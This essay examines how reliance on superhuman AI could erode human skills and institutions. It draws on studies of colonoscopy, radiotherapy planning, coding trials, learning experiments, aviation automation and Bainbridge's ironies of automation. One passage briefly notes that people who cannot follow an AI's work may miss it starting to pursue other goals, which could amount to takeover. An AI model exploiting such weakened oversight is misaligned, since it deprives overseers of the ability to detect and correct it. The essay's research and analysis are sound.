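# Superhuman AI and the reliance problem: how human research and institutions could atrophy

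## The worry and the argument behind it

The reliance problem is the worry that people will lose abilities they still need because artificial intelligence does the work better than they do. If an AI reliably gives better answers than a doctor, a researcher or a civil servant, it makes sense to ask the AI, and practising, teaching and checking the work by hand start to seem wasteful. The abilities behind science, medicine and government might then decline even though every answer the AI gave was good. Doctors, sociologists of work, aviation psychologists and writers on AI risk have each studied parts of this problem, usually under different names.

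### A hospital over twenty years

In an invented but ordinary case, the emergency department of a mid-sized hospital buys an AI system that reads each patient's record and proposes a diagnosis. In the first year, the head of the department requires doctors to write down their own diagnosis before they open the system's. After three years, she has several thousand cases to compare. When the doctor and the system disagreed, the system was right about three times in four, and patients whose doctor overruled it did worse on average. The requirement takes ten minutes per patient, so she drops it.

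By year seven the junior doctors have never worked without the system. The weekly meeting where doctors used to argue over hard cases is now monthly, because they settle disagreements by consulting the system. In year ten the hospital's insurer starts asking for a written reason whenever a doctor departs from the system's advice, and after that few doctors do. In year thirteen two senior diagnosticians retire. The hospital could replace them, but it is short of nurses and can hire four for the same money. The regional medical school, which follows what hospitals want from its graduates, cuts its course in diagnostic reasoning from a year to a term.

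In year twenty the supplier triples its price and announces a redesigned version. The board wants to know whether the new version is as good as the old one, and whether the hospital could manage for a few months without either. The hospital could not, and nobody on the staff can compare the two versions, because nobody can work out a hard diagnosis well enough to check the machine's.

It is hard to identify the mistake, because patients did better each year than they would have under the old arrangement, and blocking any one of these decisions would have caused some avoidable misdiagnoses. The early part of the story is also plausible. *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026) quotes Eric Poon, the chief health information officer at Duke Health, on clinicians' growing dependence on such tools: "When the AI is not there, everybody is uncomfortable."

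Reliance means letting an AI do or decide something one would otherwise do or decide oneself. The department relied on its system from the first week. Dependence is reliance that has become difficult or impossible to reverse because the human alternative is gone. The hospital became dependent at some unrecorded point between the retirements and the supplier's announcement. The cause was atrophy, the decline of an ability in a person or an institution because nobody exercises or teaches it any longer. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) describes the end state as a trap in which reclaiming independent judgment is too burdensome to attempt.

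Much reliance never becomes a problem of this kind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) counts delegation as harmless when the delegate is reliable and the displaced skill seldom matters, which covers most people's use of a calculator.

### The argument in five premises

The hospital's story generalises into an argument that a reader can attack at five separate points:

1. AI gives better and cheaper answers than people do, over a widening range of work.
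2. People and institutions therefore put less effort into doing that work, learning it and checking it.
3. Abilities that nobody uses or teaches decline, and they take years to rebuild.
4. People still need some of those abilities, or value them for their own sake.
5. Those who make each decision to rely on AI do not bear its full cost, so nothing corrects the decline.

If all five hold, a society can lose abilities that it would, on reflection, have chosen to keep. Better machines, less effort and fading skill would by themselves only repeat the decline of mental arithmetic.

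The premise about AI's answers is already partly true in late 2026. Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, a system that simulates a panel of medical experts, correctly diagnosed 83.2 percent of 304 hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and 80.3 percent of 325 emergency admissions, according to ICT&health's *AI outperforms doctors in simulated medical diagnosis* (2026). Generalist physicians scored 36.1 and 46.8 percent. Both the system and the physicians began with little information and had to ask for further details or tests, which another AI supplied from the original records. Because this was a simulation and the physicians were generalists, it doesn't show superhuman capability in the strict sense of beating the best human experts at a task. Researchers at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center came closer to ordinary practice. They gave an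 OpenAI model real records from a Boston emergency department, graded its diagnoses at three moments between triage and admission, and found that overall it outperformed two experienced physicians, as Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) reports. The model saw only text, and one of the researchers doubts it would have done so well with the file of someone who had spent a month in hospital. But the model is also old. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues first described this line of work in *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), and much stronger systems have appeared since. Outside medicine, AI has proved theorems that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for decades.

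People may make less effort as AI improves. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes this process as a long series of small delegations, an accumulation of "individually rational choices". Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, expects a tipping point after which relying on human decisions no longer makes sense. The record so far is more mixed. Theo Zanos, who heads the health AI division at Northwell Health, points out in Tanner's article that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted a decade ago that machines would soon displace radiologists, but that hospitals are now shorter of radiologists than ever. The shortage is evidence against a quick collapse in demand for human experts, but it doesn't show how well those radiologists would read a scan unaided.

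*Ontological deskilling* (Germenis, 2026) discusses a randomised trial in which physicians with access to a language model did not do significantly better than physicians with conventional resources, while the model on its own did better than both groups. Presumably the doctors did not just adopt the model's answers, which is some evidence against the idea that people hand over their work as soon as something better is available. But the same result gives hospital managers a reason to take doctors out of the decision.

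The case for atrophy rests on how people become experts. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) observes that in many fields people gain expertise by repeating narrow tasks, and that these tasks are the most likely to go to AI first. A trial cited in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* provides some direct evidence. People who had worked on fractions with an AI assistant solved 57 percent of test problems once it was removed, compared with 73 percent for people who never had it. However, a trial on fractions is limited evidence about skills built over a career. Lost expertise is also slow to rebuild. If a hospital relies on AI for diagnosis for twenty years and then wants a human diagnostician, the people who could have trained one will have retired.

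Gutoreva and colleagues raise the historical objection that people have handed mental work to tools since the invention of writing, and that this usually reorganised their skills rather than causing a general decline. They think generative AI differs because it takes over weighing evidence and comparing alternatives. When earlier tools absorbed the routine part of a job, people could put the effort they saved into those tasks.

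Much of the disagreement is about whether people will still need the skills they lose. Nabil Chehade, a surgeon and executive at the MetroHealth System, told the same conference as Poon that he once worried that younger colleagues who had learned only keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen if something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, he says, they do not need to, because the technology has improved enough to handle many of the complications.

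The argument holds up against this example only if some abilities differ from open surgery. The most likely one is the ability to judge the AI's own work. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns of arrangements where people remain accountable for outcomes but lack the hands-on experience to deal with a critical failure. The hospital board was in that position when it had to assess the new version. It could have asked another AI to compare the two versions, but somebody would have had to decide whether to believe the comparison.

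People may also want to keep an ability whether or not they need it. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) argues that the deepest loss would be in the capacity to care about things. The paper treats this capacity as a set of skills: noticing that something matters, putting a vague concern into words, committing oneself without guarantees, and keeping promises with other people. These skills last only as long as people practise them. Software that drafts every letter and picks the best option removes occasions for practice, and a better AI removes more of them. Rousse offers a philosophical argument and no measurements, so the size of the effect is unknown. The argument does show that perfect reliability would not resolve every version of the worry.

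The claim about costs explains why the decline might continue after people had noticed it. When a hospital decides to keep fewer diagnosticians, the savings arrive within the year and go to the department that made the decision. Much of the harm falls on other hospitals that would have hired its trainees, and on patients fifteen years later. Economists call this an external cost. A hospital that bore all the harm itself would pay to keep a few diagnosticians. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies similar reasoning to institutions: decisions that are reasonable one at a time can together weaken the bodies through which people challenge decisions and change course.

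Chehade is more hopeful. "We are smart enough, ultimately, to find solutions," he says, though he adds that people have to work towards them. Whether they do depends largely on whether someone is responsible for that work. Licensing exams and public funding for training exist partly because no single hospital would pay for a whole profession's skills. Where these arrangements keep working, the fifth premise is false.

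### What the worry is not

The argument applies even if the AI is neither hostile nor faulty, and the hospital's system worked throughout. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) reprints an older warning that humanity might "drift into a position of such dependence on the machines" that it could no longer practically refuse their decisions. The passage expressly excludes cases where humans voluntarily hand over power or machines seize it.

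The reliance problem differs from AI takeover, in which a system with its own goals acts against the people it is supposed to serve. But reliance can make a takeover harder to detect, because people who cannot follow an AI's work are less likely to notice that it has started pursuing something else. The two can also have similar outcomes. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* describes a future in which people are numerous and prosperous but have permanently lost any influence over where civilisation goes. The paper treats delegating decisions as routine, and as an existential concern only when people permanently lose the ability to revise the arrangement.

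Job loss is also a separate problem from loss of skill. A radiologist can keep her job for twenty years while gradually losing the ability to read scans unaided, and translators who are laid off can still translate, at least for a while.

The worry is about material dependence on AI, not emotional attachment to chatbots. The doctors in the example might well dislike their system and still depend on it. The literature draws this boundary less clearly. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks into 24 groups. It puts emotional and material dependence together under "overreliance and unsafe use", but lists the danger of people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" separately, under the loss of human agency. Job quality and AI systems with conflicting goals also have their own headings.

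### Enfeeblement, complacency and deskilling

Slattery and colleagues also complain that researchers use one word for several risks and several words for the same risk. The terms for the reliance problem are less consistent than those for most risks, because three research communities came to the problem separately.

Writers on AI risk use the term "enfeeblement" for a broad decline in human abilities caused by dependence on AI. Rousse credits the term to the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who in 2019 pictured people as "passengers on a cruise ship run by machines", no longer able to maintain their own civilisation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) uses it for any physical or mental weakening that results from AI's assistance or interference, and recommends that societies keep measuring abilities such as attention span, numeracy and literacy to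 detect any decline. Some authors class enfeeblement as a catastrophic risk. The term is suited to describing whole societies, and the writing about it relies much more on scenarios than on data.

The term "complacency" comes from aviation and from human factors, the study of how people work with machines. It means checking a system less because it has usually been right. A related term, automation bias, means following a machine's advice over better evidence or one's own sound judgment. Both are momentary lapses. A pilot who has stopped watching the instruments may still fly well, and can correct the lapse by looking at them again. But checking is also practice, so someone who stops checking for long enough may lose the ability to do it.

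Deskilling has two meanings. Sociologists of work began using the word in the 1970s, when they debated whether managers were using machines and close supervision to break skilled jobs into pieces that cheaper workers could do. In that sense, a job can lose its skill even if no worker has forgotten anything. In medicine the word usually refers to the person, and here it means losing a skill through disuse. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* adds two related terms, and credits the physicians Berzin and Topol with introducing all three together. Never-skilling is failing to acquire a skill because an AI did the work that would have taught it, as with the hospital's junior doctors. Mis-skilling is learning the AI's errors as if they were correct.

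Germenis adds a case that doesn't involve disuse: when genetic research changes how diseases are classified, a doctor's intact skills may no longer fit her patients. The remedy for that is retraining, regardless of what the machines do. Germenis notes that the natural test for deskilling through disuse is whether clinicians can still perform the task without assistance. The department in the example dropped such a test in year three to save ten minutes per patient.

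## Deskilling: how people lose abilities they stop using, or never gain them

A test without the AI shows how well a doctor works alone now. A poor result shows deskilling only if she used to do better alone. For experienced doctors, a hospital may have years of unaided results to compare against.

Never-skilling is hard to detect because the person has no earlier performance to compare with. When a junior doctor who has always used an AI does badly without it, the AI may have kept her from learning, or she may just be a beginner. An examiner can only tell which by comparing her with similar doctors who trained without the AI, and those become hard to find once every hospital uses one.

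An ordinary exam can miss mis-skilling, in which people learn the AI's errors, because the person feels competent and gets most things right. *AI as Teammate* (Tsim, Gutoreva and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which medical students read misleading explanations from an AI. Their diagnoses were less accurate than diagnoses made with no explanation, and their confidence no longer tracked whether they were right. To find out whether such errors persist, researchers would need to test people later on cases that the AI gets wrong.

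*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) uses K₀ for what a person can do unaided before a period of AI use, K₁ for what she can do unaided afterwards, and ΔK = K₁ − K₀ for the change. Deskilling is a negative ΔK. A learner's ΔK is usually positive even if the AI is holding her back, because she still learns something. To measure never-skilling, researchers have to estimate how much more she would have gained without the AI. Nobody can observe both gains in the same person, so the best evidence comes from randomised trials. AI companies' usage records don't help, because they show what people produce with the AI and not what they could do without it.

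The two problems may also differ in how easily people recover. Simar Bajaj, a medical student and journalist, and the trauma surgeon Joseph Sakran argue that a doctor who has forgotten how to reason may be able to relearn it, but one who never learned may not manage to learn it later. 凤凰网's *专家警示医学生过度依赖AI* (2026), a Chinese news report on their article, gives their example. Trainees used to struggle to list the possible diagnoses, leave some out, and learn from the embarrassment. Now they can get a nearly perfect list from a chatbot. Rachael Bedard, a practising doctor, writes in The Straits Times' *AI made me a better doctor. It may be making doctors-in-training worse* (2026) that AI improves her own work but that she worries about its effect on her students. The claim about relearning is plausible but still a guess, because doctors who trained with chatbots are only starting their careers.

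### The Polish colonoscopy study

Colonoscopy is a good place to study deskilling because doctors already track their results. An endoscopist passes a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one, and higher rates are associated with better cancer prevention.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that had joined a trial of AI polyp detection. In November and December 2021, the centres installed an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen. From then on, the date of the examination determined whether the AI was on or off. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without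 AI in the three months after. They left out each centre's first 100 colonoscopies after installation to let the doctors get used to the system.

The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged 27.6 years of experience. Before they began using AI, they found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). After they began using it, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent) when working without it. The absolute drop was 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and the relative drop was about 21 percent. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more of the later patients.

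The missing adenomas were probably not the most dangerous ones. The number of advanced adenomas per examination barely changed (0.062 before and 0.063 after), and the doctors found six cancers in the earlier period and eight in the later one. But advanced adenomas and cancers are both rare enough that a study of this size could easily miss a moderate change.

The main objection is that this was an observational before-and-after comparison, so anything else that changed that winter could look like an effect of the AI. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which left the centres free to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second. Busier doctors may search less carefully. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent inspecting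 the bowel while withdrawing the camera, which would be the obvious way to check.

The patients changed as well. Their median age fell from 62 to 59, which would lower the detection rate, and the share of men rose from 38 to 45 percent, which would raise it. The reason for referral was unknown for more than a third of the patients. Budzyń and colleagues reply that, after adjusting for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31 percent lower after the AI arrived. The adjustment can't account for differences the centres didn't record, and the researchers list workload as a possible confounder.

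Budzyń and colleagues also defend the short study period, arguing that doctors this experienced were unlikely to change much in a few months for unrelated reasons. That is reasonable, but it also makes forgetting a less likely explanation. It would be odd for skills built over 27 years to fade in three months when an AI helped with only about half the examinations. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors became less motivated and less focused when working without the AI, which would be a change in attention, closer to complacency than to a lost skill.

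With the AI switched on, the doctors in the study found adenomas in 25.3 percent of patients, less than the 28.4 percent they had found alone a few months earlier. Perhaps their own searching had deteriorated so much that the AI made up only part of the loss. But a heavier workload, or patients with fewer adenomas to find, would produce the same pattern. Many randomised trials have found that AI raises detection, but Budzyń and colleagues note that those trials exaggerated the benefit if the doctors in them did worse than usual on their days without AI.

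Some of the decline may also be statistical, because unusually good results tend to be followed by results closer to the average. The detection rate fell by 12.1 points at the centre where it had started highest, at 39.7 percent. But it fell at all four centres, and only four endoscopists improved.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest that the doctors were reallocating their skills. An endoscopist who trusts the AI to spot polyps might spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. They consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities that doctors need when the AI is off. It is a fair description of what good automation does, but the Polish data contain no sign of a compensating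 gain. In their reply to this and other letters, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for proper trials.

### Follow-up studies

A larger trial in Norway found no clear loss of skill after doctors stopped using the AI. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Norway's national registry uses this measure because it doesn't require a laboratory result.

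| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven with 100 to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

For the experienced group, the odds of finding a polyp after the AI was removed were 0.93 times the odds before it was introduced (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The low end of that interval would mean a fall in the detection rate from 28.3 to about 23 percent. So the trial is evidence against a large lasting loss, but it can't rule out a moderate one.

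Pedersen and colleagues think a difference in study design explains why their result differs from the Polish one. The Polish doctors were still using the AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had given it up. The effect may therefore be temporary and disappear once doctors stop using the AI. That would be reassuring about doctors' underlying ability, but less so about unexpected breakdowns, because when a hospital's AI fails for an afternoon, its doctors are, like the Polish ones, regular users working briefly without it.

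The Norwegian trial is weaker evidence on never-skilling. The less experienced doctors reached the final phase an average of about 17 months after the first, and they might have improved over that time anyway. The trial had no comparison group that trained entirely without AI, so we can't tell whether they improved as much as they would have without it. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase.

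According to the 2025 editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues at a single centre found no decline in unaided detection after the centre adopted AI. The study covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies, and endoscopists who started with a detection rate of at least 25 percent improved even in examinations without AI. However, the study team included developers of the AI, and Pedersen and colleagues point out that endoscopists' skills can change over three years for other reasons.

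*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews the evidence on AI and doctors' reasoning. It classes the Polish result as a "signal", meaning a finding from a single study or from a design open to confounding. The review's nine central studies don't include the Norwegian trial, which would have been a further reason for caution.

The evidence that AI helps while it is in use is much stronger. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial with 105,934 participants in which AI support raised the number of breast cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women screened and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Those figures don't measure how well the radiologists would read scans without the AI, but they do show that switching it off to protect that skill would mean missing about one or two more cancers for every 1,000 women screened.

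### Learning with an AI at hand

Never-skilling is easier to study in software, where researchers can randomly assign people to learn something new with or without help. Researchers at Anthropic, which develops the AI model Claude, gave 52 software engineers a basic coding task that required them to learn a programming library. Everyone could search the web and read instructions, and half also had an AI assistant. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports that the AI group then averaged 50 percent on a quiz about the task, compared with 67 percent for the others. The AI group did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code.

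The 17-point gap is a quarter of the control group's score. Fan reports it as 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a trial of this kind, and adds that the AI group did not finish significantly faster. At least in this session, the engineers who used AI learned less and gained little from using it.

Random assignment provides the missing baseline, because the engineers without AI show roughly what the others would have learned without it. The trial is therefore good evidence that AI access can reduce learning. It didn't test deskilling, since the engineers were new to the library and had no skill with it to lose. It also didn't test whether the AI group would have caught up after a month of using the library, or whether many such sessions would make someone a weaker programmer.

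The researchers used screen recordings to see how the engineers worked with the AI, and found that those who stayed engaged with the problem learned more than those who handed it to the AI. But the engineers chose their own approach, and the more curious ones may have learned more under any conditions.

Fan also covers longer trials. One gave about a thousand high-school students a GPT-4 maths tutor, which raised their scores on practice problems by 48 percent but lowered their scores on a later unaided exam by 17 percent. A version that gave hints instead of solutions caused no detectable loss. In another trial, with 120 participants, people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Together with the fractions trial, these results suggest that the Anthropic finding is not limited to one programming task.

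But some people learn more with AI. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who could use AI in a study session did better on a test taken without it, and part of the gain remained a week later. The initial gain was 0.27 standard deviations, or 0.15 when the researchers excluded students who admitted breaking the rules on that test. Here, too, the benefit went mainly to students who asked the AI to explain concepts. Those who had it write text for them lost their advantage when they could no longer use it.

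Studies that let people use AI as they choose are often larger but harder to interpret. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people who had asked an AI for help with logic puzzles later solved 3.42 per minute without it, 11 percent fewer than the 3.86 solved by people who had never asked. This may be because weaker solvers were more likely to ask for help.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracks 10,419 users of Codeforces, a competitive programming website, from 2018 to 2025. Signs of AI-reliant practice went with slower growth in skill among most users, but not among those listed on the rosters of two elite contests. The study's explanation is that these contests forbid AI, so they select people who used it to practise better and exclude people who used it to avoid practising. If so, average scores could hide a widening gap between these two groups.

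The large-scale pattern that most resembles never-skilling comes from a study of 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform. Fan reports that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on the kinds of problems that AI could solve. They scored lower on supervised tests of what they had retained but higher on unsupervised tests, presumably because many were handing in the AI's answers. However, other things about students also changed in those years, and Fan concludes that no existing study can show whether AI is reducing learning across a whole population.

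### Cancer planners and worried clinicians

There is less evidence from workplaces than from trials, but it covers gradual changes that a one-hour experiment misses. Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues (2026), in *From Future of Work to Future of Workers*, spent a year with 42 staff at a North American hospital system that had introduced an AI for planning radiotherapy. The AI drafts a plan for delivering enough radiation to destroy a tumour while sparing the organs around it, and staff review and adjust the draft.

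The system made planning 15 percent faster and the plans slightly better, by the hospital's own measures. But one of the dosimetrists, the specialists who design these plans, had normally prepared three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped after one or two. A senior oncologist told the researchers, "My intuition is rusting." By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower or less proficient at planning by hand.

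At a workshop, the researchers asked a couple of dosimetrists to make a treatment plan from scratch without the AI. They finished, but it took them longer than it used to. One participant described having "unlearned some optimizations I used to know by heart." The exercise was informal and had no comparison group. A firmer test would need timings from before the system arrived, for tumours of similar difficulty.

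Still, deskilling could go unnoticed in a well-run department, as this case shows. No staff errors appeared in the hospital's figures, and the plans stayed within acceptable limits. One administrator asked, "If everything looks good, what exactly is the problem?" As long as the AI keeps running, the answer depends on whether the hospital will ever need the older skill.

Wolters Kluwer's *2026 Future Ready Healthcare Survey Report* (2026) found that 77 percent of doctors, 70 percent of nurses and 68 percent of patients were concerned about deskilling. Wolters Kluwer sells information products to hospitals and has a commercial interest in how they adopt AI. An American Medical Association survey of nearly 1,700 respondents also found deskilling to be a top concern, according to EMARKETER's *81% of doctors report AI use, but ‘deskilling’ is a top concern* (2026).

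These surveys measure worry, which may have come before any loss of skill. In Wolters Kluwer's figures, the share of doctors who had never used AI at work fell from 43 percent in 2025 to 9 percent in 2026, so many respondents had been using it for a year or less. They may be right about what will happen, but few of them could be describing a skill that had already been lost.

### Older tools

People have long worried about losing skills to tools. The older cases are useful because enough time has passed to ask what skills people lost, whether anyone measured the loss, and whether anyone missed those skills.

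In Plato's *Phaedrus*, written in the fourth century BC, Socrates tells of an Egyptian king who rejects the invention of writing because he expects people to stop exercising their memories and to seem wise without being so. He was partly right about memory, since few people in literate societies can recite a long poem by heart, as performers in oral cultures did. Nobody measured the decline, and few people regret it, because a written text preserves the words better than memory does. The king's complaint about false wisdom fits AI better than it fits writing, because a reader has to follow a book's argument to use it, while someone with a chatbot can hand in a correct answer without understanding it.

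Calculators made people slower at long division, which few adults miss, and ended the everyday use of slide rules and tables of logarithms. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart combined 79 studies in 1986 and found that pupils who used calculators alongside ordinary lessons generally kept or improved their pencil-and-paper skills, except in fourth grade, where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. But these pupils were still learning arithmetic by hand. The studies show that a tool can be harmless when schools keep teaching the skill it replaces, so they offer less reassurance about places like the hospital in the opening example, which stopped teaching the skill its tool replaced.

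Satellite navigation has eroded people's ability to find their own way, as the information-systems researcher Tapani Rinta-Kahila notes in Scientific American. His own research found a similar loss of skill in accountants who no longer had their software. In a 2020 study, Louisa Dahmani and Véronique Bohbot tested 50 drivers and found that those who had used satellite navigation most had the worst spatial memory when navigating without it. When the researchers retested 13 of the drivers three years later, those who had used it more since the first test showed a steeper decline. The retested group was small, and the drivers chose how much to use the device. Most people miss the skill only when their phone battery dies, and they usually just arrive late.

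Pilots are the closest precedent, because they are experts who supervise a machine that usually flies well and must take over when it can't. In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues put 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and reduced the automation. The pilots, even those who seldom practised, could still control the aircraft by hand, but they had more trouble with mental tasks such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising instrument failures. This is a bad sign for medicine and research, where AI mostly takes over mental work.

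Weak manual flying skills have sometimes contributed to passengers' deaths. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The crew stalled the aircraft, which they could have kept flying, and all 228 people on board died. French investigators cited, among other causes, the co-pilots' lack of training in flying by hand at high altitude. This is closer to never gaining a skill than to losing one. Flying has become much safer over the decades, partly because of automation, so the accident doesn't justify removing the autopilot.

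Chehade thinks younger surgeons can do without open surgery, but the US Federal Aviation Administration wants pilots to keep their manual skills, and advises them to switch off the autopilot regularly and fly by hand. Bajaj and Sakran similarly want trainee doctors to regularly work without AI.

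## Complacency: why people stop checking a system that is usually right

Regular practice can keep pilots and doctors skilled, but skilled people still miss a machine's errors if they don't look for them. Complacency and automation bias can both occur without any loss of ability. A radiologist is complacent if she only glances at a scan because the AI has marked it clear. She shows automation bias if she sees a shadow and suspects a tumour, but drops the idea because the AI found nothing.

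A hospital could tell complacency from deskilling by giving the radiologist the scan again and warning her that the AI got it wrong. If she now finds the tumour, she had the skill but didn't use it. If she still misses it, but would have found it five years ago, she has lost the skill. The Polish colonoscopy study didn't include such a test, so its result could reflect either problem.

### Bainbridge's ironies

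The classic account of complacency is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, about industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator stood by. She argued that designers automate because they think operators are unreliable, but they can automate only the tasks they know how to specify. This leaves the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails.

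Taking over from a computer requires skills that watching it doesn't exercise. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting in a few smooth steps, but after years of watching a computer do it, the same operator may overshoot back and forth like a beginner. Operators also forget facts about the plant that they seldom use. Even those who remember everything need time to work out what the plant is doing now, and operators who ran plants by hand would arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for it. Operators are also most likely to have to take over when something unusual has gone wrong, which takes more skill to handle than routine operation. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her time were relying on former manual operators, whose skills the next generation would not have.

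Watching is also hard. Laboratory studies have found that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display where almost nothing happens. Engineers can add an alarm, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails. Managers can make operators log the readings, but people can write down numbers without taking them in.

Bainbridge's most serious point is that monitoring the computer is an "impossible task" even for an operator who never gets bored. The company installed the computer because it controls the process better than he does. It takes more factors into account and works faster, so he can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can only judge whether they look acceptable. But if the company automated because his judgment wasn't good enough, his sense of what looks acceptable is a poor standard for checking those decisions.

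She suggested that operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on simulators. If people had to check the computer's decisions in detail, the computer would have to work by methods and at a speed they could follow, even when another method worked better. Faking failures to keep operators alert would backfire, because operators would stop trusting the system. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because they give operators so little practice.

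Some of this argument about control rooms doesn't apply well to medicine or research. A doctor reading an AI's diagnosis isn't watching a motionless display, and she often has minutes to think where an operator might have seconds. The impossible task applies better, because it arises whenever the machine is better than the person checking it. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* reviewed three fields that rely heavily on technology and found that systems had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

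### How reliability reduces checking

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers fly a simulated aircraft while a computer monitored the engine gauges for faults. When the computer's reliability stayed constant, the volunteers caught about a third of the faults it missed. When its reliability alternated between high and low, they caught about four fifths. They did well in both conditions when monitoring the gauges was their only job. In a 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency appears when other tasks compete for attention, that it affects experts as well as novices, and that practice alone doesn't cure it. They also found that training and instructions don't prevent automation bias.

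People may check a system less carefully when it is better. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites a 2022 experiment in which recruiters with a high-quality AI read résumés less carefully and made worse choices than recruiters with a deliberately imperfect one.

In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues studied 36 programmers who each completed six tasks with an AI coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an error that the supplied tests caught in two, and had an error that the tests missed in two. Although the researchers had told the programmers that the tests covered only basic functions, they fixed the error that the tests missed in only 28 of 71 tasks. In 34 of the other 43, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

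Skill explains part of this. Beginners fixed 17 percent of the hidden errors, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. But 16 people fixed one hidden error and missed the other, and on average they reported checking more thoroughly when they fixed the error than when they missed it. That looks more like a lapse of attention than a lack of skill, though some tasks were much harder than others.

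A visible failure made the programmers more careful, but perhaps not for long. When the next task had a hidden error, they fixed it half the time. When a task with correct code came in between, they fixed the error in 1 of 11 tasks, though those tasks came from only six people. The agent's code was wrong in four of the six tasks, far more often than most people would tolerate at work, which would probably make programmers unusually suspicious.

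### When a check stops paying

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular AI users, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when time was short, or when the AI had done well so far. Checking less in these cases can be a sensible use of limited time.

Checking an AI's answers stops being worthwhile once errors are rare enough. Suppose, with invented numbers, that checking an answer costs $4, a missed error costs $1,000, and the checker catches 60 percent of errors. If the AI makes one error in 100 answers, the average check prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × $1,000 = $6 in losses, so it is worth making. If the AI improves to one error in 200, the average check prevents only $3 in losses, less than it costs. The break-even point is one error in 150.

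Suppose the checker loses skill and her catch rate halves to 30 percent. A check then prevents an average loss of only 3 even when the AI makes one error in 100, so checking isn't worthwhile at that rate either. The AI would have to make more than one error in 75 for checking to be worthwhile.

This makes the decision to stop checking hard to reverse. Suppose the AI improves to one error in 200 and a hospital department sensibly stops checking. After some years without practice, its doctors' catch rate has halved. Then a new version of the AI, or a change in the patients, brings the error rate back to one in 100. A department that had kept its skills would start checking again, but this one would have to retrain its doctors first, because they now catch too few errors to make checking worthwhile. It may not even know that the error rate has doubled, because it used to find out by checking.

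The calculation also leaves out the value of practice. At one error in 200, a check has a burden of 4 and prevents an average harm of 3, a net loss of 1 for the current patient. The check would still be worth making if the practice prevented more than 1 in harm to future patients, but a doctor with a full waiting room has little reason to count that. The example also treats every error as equally harmful, which ignores rare failures that do much more harm.

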